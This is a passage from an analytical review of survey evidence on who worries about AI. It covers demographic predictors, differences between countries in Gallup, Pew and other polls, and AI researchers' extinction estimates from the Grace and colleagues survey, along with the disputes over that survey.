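Rafe and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence for cultural theory. If worldviews shape fear in general, people who worry about AI should also worry about unrelated dangers. As this predicts, the Extreme Alarm group thought speeding, aggressive driving, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel were worse problems in their communities than the less concerned groups did. On a scale where 1 is a major problem and 3 is no problem, the Extreme Alarm group rated speeding at 1.38 on average, compared with 1.59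 for the AI Ambivalent group.

That pattern is compatible with cultural theory, but other explanations fit it too, and the researchers didn't measure anyone's cultural values. An anxious temperament would produce the same result, and so would a habit of choosing the most extreme answer on any scale. There is some sign of such a habit in the data. The method assumes that, within a group, people's answers to one question are unrelated to their answers to another. This assumption failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions, with the failures concentrated among questions that shared a format. Rafe and colleagues regard such failures as normal for data of this kind, and they are, but a habit of choosing extreme answers would also produce them.

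The Moderate Skeptics, not the people most alarmed about AI, judged it most harshly as a driver, which doesn't fit an explanation based on general fearfulness. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to trust in AI, but that is hard to reconcile with their own figures, since 79% of the Extreme Alarm group distrusted AI with important decisions, compared with only 46% of the Moderate Skeptics.

### Gender, age, knowledge and trust

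Gender is the most consistent of the other predictors. In Pew's 2024 survey, men had about twice the odds women had of being AI Ambivalent rather than Concerned Pragmatists (odds ratio 1.96). If 15% of the women in those two groups were AI Ambivalent, about 26% of the men would be. Men weren't significantly less likely than women to be extremely alarmed, so the gap is mostly in who is unconcerned. In the Clearer Thinking survey, being a woman had a coefficient of 0.25, the largest of any trait that mattered. But gender made no difference to support for regulation in the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied.

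Rafe and colleagues found that people over 65 were more concentrated in the middle levels of concern about AI than people aged 30 to 49. The older group had half the odds of being AI Ambivalent and 30% lower odds of Extreme Alarm. Older people, who are often said to be more worried about AI, may therefore seem more or less concerned depending on whether a pollster counts everyone who is worried or only those who are extremely worried.

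Education made almost no difference in the same analysis. Income had a small effect in a surprising direction. Each step up a nine-step income scale lowered the odds of being AI Ambivalent by 5%, so the odds for the richest people were about a third lower than for the poorest. Black respondents' odds of Extreme Alarm were 1.4 times those of white respondents. Rafe and colleagues connect this with the use of algorithms in policing and credit scoring, though they didn't test that explanation.

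Evidence on whether knowledge of AI is linked to concern is mixed, and much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure knowledge. Travis M. found no link between self-rated knowledge and concern, even when testing for a sudden rise or fall in concern at high levels of knowledge. But only one of the 403 participants claimed to know nothing and ten called themselves experts, so the study could not have detected a difference confined to real experts. Lundgren and Tallberg found that more knowledgeable people were more supportive of regulation.

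Studies of nursing students have found much stronger links. *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* reported a correlation of −0.43 between the two among 1,482 students, which means that each accounts for about 19% of the variation in the other. But students are a narrow group, and AI anxiety is a particular kind of concern. The anxiety scale in a second study, *Insights into the relationship between anxiety and attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, had one section on learning to use AI and another on being replaced by it. People become less nervous about learning to use AI once they have learned, but this has no bearing on whether they think AI could kill them.

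In the second study, the predictors accounted for 50% of the variation in AI anxiety, but this tells us little because the strongest by far was the students' attitude to AI, and disliking AI is nearly the same thing as being anxious about it. Students who didn't use AI were more anxious, as were women. Older students were more anxious on a simple comparison, with a correlation of 0.42, but slightly less anxious than younger ones once the researchers controlled for attitudes and the other traits.

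A literature review in *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) concludes that people who trust government, science and the media are more likely to accept AI in public life, and that political identity affects which institutions people trust. Yet in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms predicted support for regulation. Trust in government could have opposing effects on support for regulation, because it may lead people to think both that officials would regulate AI well and that they already have the matter under control.

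### How much the predictors explain

The studies report their results in different units, so the comparison in the table below is rough. The second column squares a correlation where there is one. The figures for party and ideology in Pew's data come from a standard conversion of odds ratios into correlations, and the YouGov figure assumes equal numbers of liberals and conservatives. The last column gives the share of variation that all the predictors in the model explained together. Rafe and colleagues instead used a *pseudo-R²*, which compares the model's fit with that of a model with no predictors. It tends to be lower than an ordinary share of variation, but 0.025 is still very low.

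| Predictor | Rough share of variation | What people answered about | All predictors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-world beliefs | 15% | Severity of a global risk, technological for about one person in five (Billet and colleagues) | 15% for the five facets |
| Four cultural values | 14–15%, beyond background traits | Benefits of AI, in 2021 (O'Shaughnessy and colleagues) | 26–27% |
| Spirituality | 6% | Concern about autonomous weapons (Travis M.) | 8%, for average concern |
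| Conservatism | 5% | Concern about AI and inequality (Travis M.) | 8%, for average concern |
| Gender | 3% | Concern about autonomous weapons (Travis M.) | 8%, for average concern |
| Liberal or conservative | 3% | Concern about AI ending humanity, in 2026 (YouGov) | Ideology only |
| Party, and ideology within party | Under 1% each | Extreme rather than strong concern about everyday harms (Rafe and colleagues) | Pseudo-R² of 0.025 |
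| Religiosity, self-rated knowledge | None detected | Average concern about 16 issues (Travis M.) | 8% |

The two largest figures are for predictors that partly measure the same thing as the outcome, and neither outcome is concern about AI. In the studies that did measure concern about AI, the traits explain very little of it.

The twelve traits explained 8% of the variation in average concern, and noise in the measure of concern is unlikely to account for much of the rest. Travis M. averaged 16 answers from each person, which removes most of the random error. If any two of the answers had a correlation of 0.3, for example, the average would have a reliability of about 0.87, so about 87% of its variation would reflect consistent differences between people. Some of the unexplained variation may come from a habit of ticking high or low numbers, which would also produce consistent differences.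 Another part comes from poorly measured traits, particularly knowledge. But a good deal of it is probably a real difference in how people feel about AI that religion, politics and demographic traits do not capture.

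## Differences between countries

A person's country seems to predict their feelings about AI better than their religion or party does. In a 2026 Gallup poll of 37 countries, 74% of the Americans who had heard of AI said it worried them, while in the median country only 41% reported any negative feeling. So the United States is at least 33 percentage points above the median country, about twice the gap YouGov found between American liberals and conservatives over AI ending humanity.

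Americans might worry more because they know more about AI, because they are richer and have more to lose, or because they distrust the people in charge of it. To test these explanations, we first need to know what the pollsters asked, since people in the same country can seem worried in one poll and optimistic in another.

### What the polls found

*AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presents the first results of a poll that Gallup is running with Microsoft and plans to extend to more than 140 countries. Gallup questioned about 1,000 people in each country between April and July, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). India, Australia and Malaysia are not in the results yet.

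Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries, all but the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Positive feelings were most common in China (90%), Singapore (89%) and Kenya (87%). *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* (Antipov, 2026) lists the seven most worried countries, all rich and Western: the United States (74%), the Netherlands (67%), Canada (64%), the United Kingdom (63%), New Zealand (61%), Ireland (60%) and Malta (57%).

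People were more hopeful about AI's effect on their own lives than on their countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that majorities in 25 countries expected AI to improve their daily lives, but majorities in only 18 expected it to be good for their country.

Pew Research Center also surveyed 37 countries in 2026 and asked about jobs. Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries, according to *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026). *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports the same pattern for expectations of job losses. Americans were the third most pessimistic, with 71% expecting fewer jobs (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026).

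The research firm Public First asked over 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the balance of opinion was most negative in the United States and Canada, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. It was most positive in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

| Poll | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
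| Gallup, 37 countries, 2026 | Whether they felt each of several emotions about AI, yes or no | Worry highest in the United States, at 74% |
| Pew, 37 countries, 2026 | Whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs | 71% of Americans expect fewer; the view is more common in high-income than middle-income countries |
| Pew, 25 countries, 2025 | Whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | About half more concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece; median 34% |
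| Public First, 15 countries, 2026 | Whether AI will make society better or worse | Most negative in the United States and Canada, most positive in Nigeria |

### Why the rankings disagree

Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* reports that Brazil was among the most concerned countries in its 2025 survey, but Brazil was among the most optimistic in Public First's poll a year later. Brazilians may have changed their minds, or the two organisations may have reached different kinds of Brazilian. The same people could also have given both answers, since someone can expect AI to make society better by improving hospitals and schools, yet feel more concerned than excited because of AI scam calls.

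Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes how Gallup tested draft questions in interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. One question asked whether AI made them feel "more hopeful or more worried" about the future, and many refused to choose. An Indian participant said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup replaced the question with separate yes-or-no questions about each emotion.

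Survey results differ greatly depending on whether people are asked if they are worried or if they are more concerned than excited. Gallup found 74% of Americans worried, while Pew Research Center found 52% more concerned than excited in June 2026. If everyone in Pew's 52% would also tell Gallup they were worried, another 22% of Americans are worried but at least as excited as concerned.

The choice of question can even reverse which of two countries appears more worried. Suppose 70% of people in country A are equally worried and excited, 10% are only worried and 20% are only excited. In country B, 45% are only worried and 55% are only excited. Gallup's question would show that 80% of people are worried in A and 45% in B. Pew's would show that 10% of people are more concerned than excited in A and 45% in B.

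Mixed feelings about AI are common. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 68% of people surveyed in 47 countries were optimistic and 61% were worried, so at least 29% were both. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, by the polling company Ipsos, also found that excitement and nervousness were nearly equal worldwide and that the same people often felt both.

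Another problem is that Public First's published ranking doesn't show how many people have no opinion. It uses a net score, which is the share of people who expect AI to make society better minus the share who expect it to make society worse. A country split 45% to 40% gets the same net score as one split 10% to 5%, though 85% of people in the second country chose neither answer. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits.

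Gallup also limited its questions about feelings to people who had heard of AI, so the results cover 96% of adults in Singapore but only 12% in Malawi, or roughly 120 of the 1,000 people questioned there. A sample of 120 has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and Malawians who have heard of AI are probably better educated and better connected than those who haven't.

Many people who have heard of AI have never tried it. ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026) reports that 57% of those questioned in the median country had never used it. Lau and Nugroho found that many non-users gave reasoned answers in the test interviews, but Gallup is still checking whether this holds in the full poll.

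### Worry and catastrophe

Gallup measures awareness, use, trust, expected impact and emotions, but not whether people think AI could kill billions or cause human extinction. One South African in the test interviews was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's 15th employee, but he was also uneasy about jobs and afraid that "this thing is gonna kill us". A British participant was mainly worried about jobs for people early in their careers. Both could truthfully tell Gallup that AI worries them, and Gallup would record the same answer for both.

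In the United States, about three-quarters of those aware of AI are worried, but only 27% of the voters in The Argument's poll thought extinction likely. *People around the world see a winner on AI*, an article on the Public First poll, describes Americans as increasingly worried about misinformation, AI's use of resources and its effect on jobs. These worries could put the United States at the top of a ranking of countries by concern even if Americans were no more likely than others to expect a catastrophe.

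A country's place in the general rankings is therefore a poor guide to where belief in catastrophe is highest. A country where many people worry, but almost only about jobs, could rank above one where fewer people worry but most of those who do fear extinction. The explanations below are for general worry, trust and optimism, because those are what the large international polls have measured.

### Wealth

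The simplest explanation is that people in richer countries have more to lose. An accountant in Toronto may see AI mainly as a competitor, while a farmer in Nigeria who lives a day's travel from the nearest agronomist may have no adviser on crop disease except AI. GZERO Media says optimism in developing countries is often linked to hopes that AI will bring economic growth and wider opportunities.

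Melbourne Business School reports that 39% of people in advanced economies trust AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging economies. The dominant emotion was worry in many of the advanced economies and optimism in the emerging ones.

But income leaves a lot unexplained. Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world, and among people who know about AI, 77% of Singaporeans think it will help their country, compared with 36% of Americans. Egypt and Palestine are much poorer than the United States but share its unusual balance of feelings about AI. In *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), Diego-Rosell says that people who already live with a lot of worry and stress may carry those feelings over to AI, though Gallup's data can't show how much this matters.

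Rich Western countries also differ from each other. In YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were consistently more likely to be negative about AI than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Britain and Denmark are both rich, so income can't easily explain the gap between them.

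Economic growth is harder to test as an explanation than income. Several of the most optimistic countries have grown quickly, and people there may have learned from this to expect new technology to improve their lives. But poorer countries often grow faster than rich ones, so comparing "emerging" with "advanced" economies can't separate the effect of growth from the effect of income.

### Democracy and trust in government

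*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) tests whether political institutions explain the gap between emerging and advanced economies. It uses the same 47-country survey that Melbourne Business School describes, in which 48,340 adults answered questions online between November 2024 and January 2025. For each country, it averages the answers on three measures: how far people accept the use of AI, how trustworthy they think it is, and how willing they are to trust it.

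They then compared these averages with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10 on things such as elections, civil liberties and political participation. Each country counted as one data point. The table below gives the regression coefficients for a one-point increase in the index.

| What the model held constant | Acceptance of AI | Perceived trustworthiness | Trust in AI |
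|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.133 | −0.173 | −0.179 |
| Sex, age, education and GDP per head | −0.066 | −0.104 | −0.093 |
| AI literacy | −0.034 | −0.068 | −0.051 |
| All of these | −0.046 | −0.068 | −0.044 |

All the coefficients are negative, so people in more democratic countries accept and trust AI less. After all the controls, about a third of the association with acceptance and two-fifths of the association with trustworthiness remain. The final coefficient for trust is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Kiss and Rosa-García calculate that in the full models, a country five points higher on the Democracy Index would score about 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on 1-to-7 answer scales. That is a small difference between, say, a flawed democracy and a much freer one.

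Democracy also seems to account for part of the gap in acceptance and trust between emerging and advanced economies. When the researchers added democracy to a model comparing the two groups, the emerging economies' lead shrank by 35–40%. With all the other controls added, the lead became small or statistically insignificant.

The negative association remained when the researchers left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, which looked like outliers. It also remained when they replaced the 2024 democracy scores with those for 2017, in case AI had already changed countries' politics, and when they used two other indexes of democracy.

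The link between democracy and scepticism also held for acceptance and trustworthiness after controlling for individualism, the tendency to put personal goals before those of the group. So individualism probably doesn't explain why democracies are more sceptical. The check is less informative about whether individualism has an effect of its own. The researchers also lacked cultural data for some of the 47 countries, and the 47 weren't randomly selected.

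Democracy alone accounts for 49% of the variation between countries in acceptance, and the full model accounts for 92%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 8% of the variation in Americans' average concern that Travis M.'s twelve traits accounted for. Averaging over roughly 1,000 people in each country cancels out most of the differences between individuals, which make up most of the variation in a survey of individuals. The full model also uses eleven predictors for 47 countries, and eleven columns of random numbers would be expected to account for about 24% of the variation.

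Kiss and Rosa-García suggest a few possible reasons for the association. People used to governments that don't explain their decisions may be less bothered when machines make unexplained decisions. They may also be more inclined to defer to authority or to defend whatever institutions they live under. Kiss and Rosa-García don't test these explanations. Another possibility is that newspapers and opposition politicians in democracies are freer to criticise technology companies and the governments that support them, so people hear more reasons to worry.

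Trust in government might connect democracy with attitudes to AI. Kiss and Rosa-García cite a study by Pham and colleagues of 4,004 people in eight European countries. People in the "flawed" democracies trusted government bodies more than people in the "full" democracies, and had a more positive attitude to AI overall. But the two groups did not differ in how much they trusted AI solutions, and eight countries are far too few to rule out other causes.

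Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that people across 25 countries were more likely to trust their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than to trust the United States or China. Someone who trusts a competent regulator could reasonably worry less about the same technology.

### China

China has some of the most favourable results in the Gallup poll. Besides the 90% who reported positive feelings, 35% said they used AI every day, and more than half had high trust in the accuracy of its answers. Israel, Vietnam and Nigeria were the only other countries where more than half had that much trust. Most Chinese respondents expected AI to be good for the country.

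People in China may not answer freely. The government monitors what people say and strongly promotes AI, so a respondent might think it safer to sound enthusiastic, particularly when asked about AI's effect on the country. This could inflate the Chinese figures by an amount that can't be determined from the poll alone.

There are also reasons not to dismiss the results. Worrying about AI isn't forbidden in China, and Begeek quotes the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, as writing that AI would have a "systemic impact" on the political and security environment. Questions about feelings towards a chatbot are presumably less sensitive than questions about the country's leaders. Singapore and Kenya also have almost the same share of people with positive feelings as China. If fear of the government produced China's 90%, we would need another explanation for Kenya's 87%.

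Gallup's questions allowed people to report both positive feelings and worry, so the Chinese figure for positive feelings doesn't show that few people there are worried. Kiss and Rosa-García found that dropping China doesn't change the link with democracy much.

Researchers can test for hidden opinions with a *list experiment*. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see three harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus "AI worries me". Interviewers can't tell which statements a person agreed with. If the first half agree with 1.2 statements on average and the second half with 1.5, then about 30% of people are worried. If only 15% admitted to worry when asked directly, about half of the worried people were hiding it. Running the experiment in China, Kenya and the United States would show whether Chinese respondents are more likely to hide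 their worry about AI than people elsewhere.

### Religion, AI use and the ecological fallacy

Differences between countries don't establish that religion makes people calmer about AI. Kenya and Nigeria are very religious and optimistic about AI, while the Netherlands and the United Kingdom are much more secular and worried. But Egypt and Palestine are also religious, and people there feel mostly negative about AI. Surveys of individuals in Chile and the United States are stronger evidence against the idea, since they found that more religious people tended to have more negative attitudes.

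Both patterns can be true at once. The *ecological fallacy* is assuming that what is true of groups is also true of the individuals in them. Suppose three countries each have 1,000 adults.

| Country | Religious share of adults | Religious adults who worry | Other adults who worry | All adults who worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 30% | 39% |
| B | 50% | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| C | 20% | 80% | 70% | 72% |

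In every country, religious people are 10 percentage points more likely to worry about AI risk than their compatriots. But the share of people who worry is lowest in the most religious country and highest in the least religious one. Someone who saw only the second and last columns would wrongly conclude that religious people worry less.

Even a survey of all 3,000 individuals could mislead us. Of the 1,600 religious people, 820 (51%) worry, compared with 840 (60%) of the 1,400 others. Religious people seem calmer because most of them live in country A, where everyone is calmer. To avoid this mistake, a researcher has to compare people within the same country and treat differences between countries as a separate question. Country A could be calmer because of its income, its newspapers or its government.

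In Gallup's results, people who use AI daily tend to worry less than others in their country. In the United States, 68% of daily users are worried, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who have never used AI. In Canada the figures are 54%, 72% and 69%. But the seven worried Western countries use AI more than the other 30, with an average of 29% of people using it daily compared with 17%. If we compared only those two groups of countries, we might conclude that using AI makes people worry.

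The American figures also show that AI use could explain little of the gap between countries. If using AI daily does reassure people, and every American became a daily user as calm as today's daily users, American worry would fall from 74% to 68%, which is still higher than in any other country Gallup polled. In Canada, worry would fall further, from 64% to 54%.

We don't know whether daily use reassures people. Diego-Rosell told Gault that causality was the biggest unanswered question, because people who already trust AI may be more willing to use it. In both countries, occasional users are more worried than people who have never used AI, which doesn't fit the idea that worry falls steadily with experience. High use doesn't always go with high worry. Singapore has the highest share of daily users in the poll, at 46%, and is one of the most positive countries.

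The ecological fallacy affects the research on democracy in a less obvious way. Democracy is a trait of countries, so it makes sense to compare countries, but the explanations that Kiss and Rosa-García suggest are about individuals. One is that people who defer to authority are more willing to accept AI. National averages can't show that the deferential people in a country are the ones who accept AI. The original survey has answers from tens of thousands of individuals, so researchers who also had a measure of deference could check this directly.

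### Do national differences follow evidence about AI?

None of these datasets shows that countries worry more or less because their people have better evidence about AI. Kiss and Rosa-García's models come closest, because they find a close relationship between national AI literacy and national attitudes. Democracy alone explained 49% of the variation in acceptance, and this rose to 88% when they added three measures of AI literacy, which were how much people know about AI, how well they think they can use it, and whether they have had training.

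People in emerging economies report more AI training and literacy than people in advanced economies, and they trust AI more. This is weak evidence that knowledge reduces concern, mainly because the literacy measures don't cover the arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. Training and literacy are also self-reported, and people who like AI are more likely to seek training in it. Online surveys in poorer countries may reach people who are unusually well educated and comfortable with technology.

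A more promising idea is that people worry more where they hear more warnings. English is the main or an official language in six of Gallup's seven most worried countries, all except the Netherlands. Diego-Rosell called worry about AI a "uniquely Western phenomenon", but he had not yet seen results for Germany or France, so the pattern may be mostly an English-speaking one. YouGov's nine-country poll also supports this. Gault notes that Americans have repeatedly heard from company insiders that AI could end all life on Earth.

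However, English is also an official language in Singapore, Kenya and Nigeria, where people are optimistic, and people who hear more warnings do not necessarily have better evidence. In the survey that Social Europe describes, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe, and hostility to AI on the left was specific to Britain and the United States. The difference may therefore come partly from how politicians and journalists in each country talk about AI. To separate these possibilities, a pollster would need to ask people which arguments they had heard and test whether they understood them.

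People in different countries could disagree on some questions even if they all had excellent evidence. AI might destroy many jobs in the United States, where a lot of people work in offices, and create jobs in Nigeria, where it could make up for a shortage of specialists. Americans who expect fewer jobs and Nigerians who expect a better society may both be right about their own countries.

Human extinction is different because it would happen to every country at once. If Americans typically put the chance at 20% and Nigerians at 2%, they could not both be close to the truth, and the difference would have to come from what they had heard or already believed. Asking people in many countries how likely the same catastrophe is by the same date would at least show whether such a gap exists.

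## Expertise and familiarity with the arguments among AI researchers

Some of the differences between countries may come from what people have heard about AI. But AI researchers have all heard a great deal about it, and many read the same papers and go to the same conferences, yet some still disagree sharply about the danger. According to Field, Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun puts it at effectively zero, which suggests that technical knowledge does not settle how dangerous AI is.

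### How likely researchers think extinction is

The best-known estimates come from a survey Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023 and published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025. Each respondent answered one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. All respondents also imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

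| What people gave a probability for | Number who answered | Median | Share who said at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or such disempowerment happens because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or such disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
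| Machines that outdo humans at every task have an "extremely bad" long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for any route. The medians exaggerate the gap because people tend to answer in round numbers, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of them say 10% or more. For loss of control 51% did so, compared with 47% for any route. A four-point difference between two random groups of this size could be chance.

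Respondents also disagreed much more than the median suggests. According to Kestin and Soares, the mean answer to the question about extinction by any route was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Although 68% of respondents thought good long-run effects were more likely than bad ones, almost half of this group gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad effects.

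The median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad effect from AI was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, but their answers changed more than the median shows. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Some of that fall may have come from the 2023 survey covering more conferences, though researchers from the original two conferences answered much like the others.

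### The dispute over the survey

In January 2024, news outlets reported on a survey in which AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects objections from several AI researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and he disliked being told to assume that machines will one day outdo humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions didn't say how extinction would happen.

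Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to the question on long-run effects but not to the three on extinction, which had similar medians without asking respondents to assume anything. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer. Replying to critics in AI Impacts' FAQ in October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, conceded that it isn't clear what respondents had in mind, since some wrote in risks other than extinction and the questions also cover severe disempowerment. The 5% figure therefore covers extinction and other outcomes about as bad, and nobody knows how respondents divided it between them, so it is a misreading to say that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction.

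Critics also pointed to the survey's funding. Open Philanthropy, one of the funders, supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and often treats AI as a threat to humanity. Grace says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that much of the survey's money went to paying respondents $50 each, to attract people with no special interest in the subject. The funding is a better reason to suspect the choice of questions than the answers, since respondents wrote their own numbers. Grace and colleagues have put the anonymised data and the full questionnaire online.

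It is hard to know whether the people who replied to Grace and colleagues' survey are typical of AI researchers. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't respond to the invitation and suspects that junior researchers were more likely to because they get less email. Grace and colleagues compared a sample of people who replied with a sample who didn't, and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average researcher they contacted. But these senior researchers gave much the same answers as everyone else. Mitchell also pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors may be more interested in present harms.

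Grace's best reply is that the result does not depend on people who already worried about AI. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. This makes it unlikely that committed safety researchers produced the headline figure, but sceptics may still have stayed away, as Dietterich did. When Grace's team asked people why they had declined the 2024 survey, only 12 replied, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

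A more basic objection is that nobody should ask researchers for these numbers. Dietterich doubts that respondents analyze the risks carefully. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that asking for forecasts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but thinks they are useful because they disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

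Both sides could be right, because an estimate can be a poor forecast and still accurately record what someone believes. Only the accuracy of that record matters for finding out who worries and why. The estimates would misrepresent people's beliefs if they wrote 5% when they meant one in a million. Grace thinks this is unlikely, because someone who thought the chance was tiny would naturally write 0% or 1%.

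All of these answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. Bettors on Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) were still waiting for them in March 2026, and the results do not seem to have appeared since.

One recent survey suggests that opinion has moved. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers surveyed favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, only 35% chose a slower speed and 39% chose a faster one. However, the surveys asked different questions, and researchers can favour slowing down without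 expecting a catastrophe.

### Technical skill and experience

Everyone who answered Grace and colleagues' survey had published at a leading AI venue, but some had accomplished far more than others. If technical skill made researchers more or less worried about AI risk, the most accomplished respondents' level of concern should differ clearly from that of the others, but the difference is small.

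| Researchers | Share who gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad effect |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 58% |
| At least 100 citations | 62% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56% |
| At least 5 years in their current field | 54% |
| At least 10 years in their current field | 51% |
| At least 20 years in their current field | 48% |

Citation counts make almost no difference to researchers' concern, but concern does fall with time in the field, by about ten points for the longest-serving researchers. This fits the normal-technology argument that experience makes people less afraid of extinction. It could also reflect a difference between generations, since people who entered AI recently joined a field where people already discussed extinction.

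Grace and colleagues also found the same median, 5%, among researchers in universities and in industry. This is evidence against the idea that people play down the danger when an AI company pays them, though industry includes many firms with little at stake in advanced AI. Researchers who went to university in Asia gave extinction a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who went in Europe and North America. When asked about long-run effects, however, the Asian group gave an extremely bad effect 5%, the same as the North Americans, and an extremely good one 15%, compared with 10% for the North Americans. They also expected machines to outdo humans at every task about 11 years sooner, so they may expect larger effects of every kind.

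These comparisons are all among experts, so they can't show whether expertise matters across the whole population. Researchers and the public differ much more, at least in general attitudes. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and compared their answers with a 2023 survey of the British public. They found that 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

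Researchers and the public were much closer on harms. When they picked possible negative impacts from a list, both groups had the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers therefore seem to differ from the public mostly in seeing more benefits. That could be because they understand AI better, or because people who expect little good from AI are unlikely to make a career of it.

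However, researchers were clearly less worried than the public about hypothetical AI that has experiences of its own. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. It found that 46% of researchers and 59% of the public agreed that such AI would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without experiences, and that 17% of researchers and 41% of the public thought developers should never choose to build it.

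Grace and colleagues found that 55% of the researchers they surveyed thought people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, which is the deficit model again. But the researchers typically gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome, so they can't think all such concern is a misunderstanding.

O'Donovan and colleagues say that their results support a claim like MacKenzie's, that the people closest to a technology are the least certain about it. Their survey is weak evidence for this because it shows that researchers worry about many different things, and a group can have varied opinions while each member is quite sure of their own. To test the claim, they would have to ask researchers, managers and customers how confident each of them was in the same judgement.

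### Thinking about the arguments

Familiarity with the arguments seems to predict concern a little better than technical skill does. In Grace and colleagues' survey, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median 9% chance of extinction, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it.

One of the paper's tables suggests a far bigger difference, but it probably contains an error. In it, 71% of people who had thought a lot gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad effect, compared with 34% of people who had thought little. Across all 2,704 respondents the share was 38%, or about 1,030 people. If 71% were correct, these two groups would account for about 1,000 of them, leaving fewer than 30 among the other 970 or so respondents, most of whom had presumably thought a moderate amount. The table gives 41% as the share of the thoughtful group who saw more than a 10%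 chance of an extremely *good* effect. If someone swapped the two numbers by accident, the corrected table would match the overall share and the paper's other figures. The gap would then be 41% compared with 34%, and people who think more about AI would give slightly more weight to both extremes.

Grace and colleagues note that even a genuine gap could arise because worried people think about the risks more.

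Field measured familiarity more directly, by asking people how well they knew particular concepts from AI safety. One was "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew it at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Similarly, 29% of people who knew instrumental convergence well expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, while 41% of the others did. Field suggests that many sceptics have never encountered the arguments, rather than having considered and rejected them.

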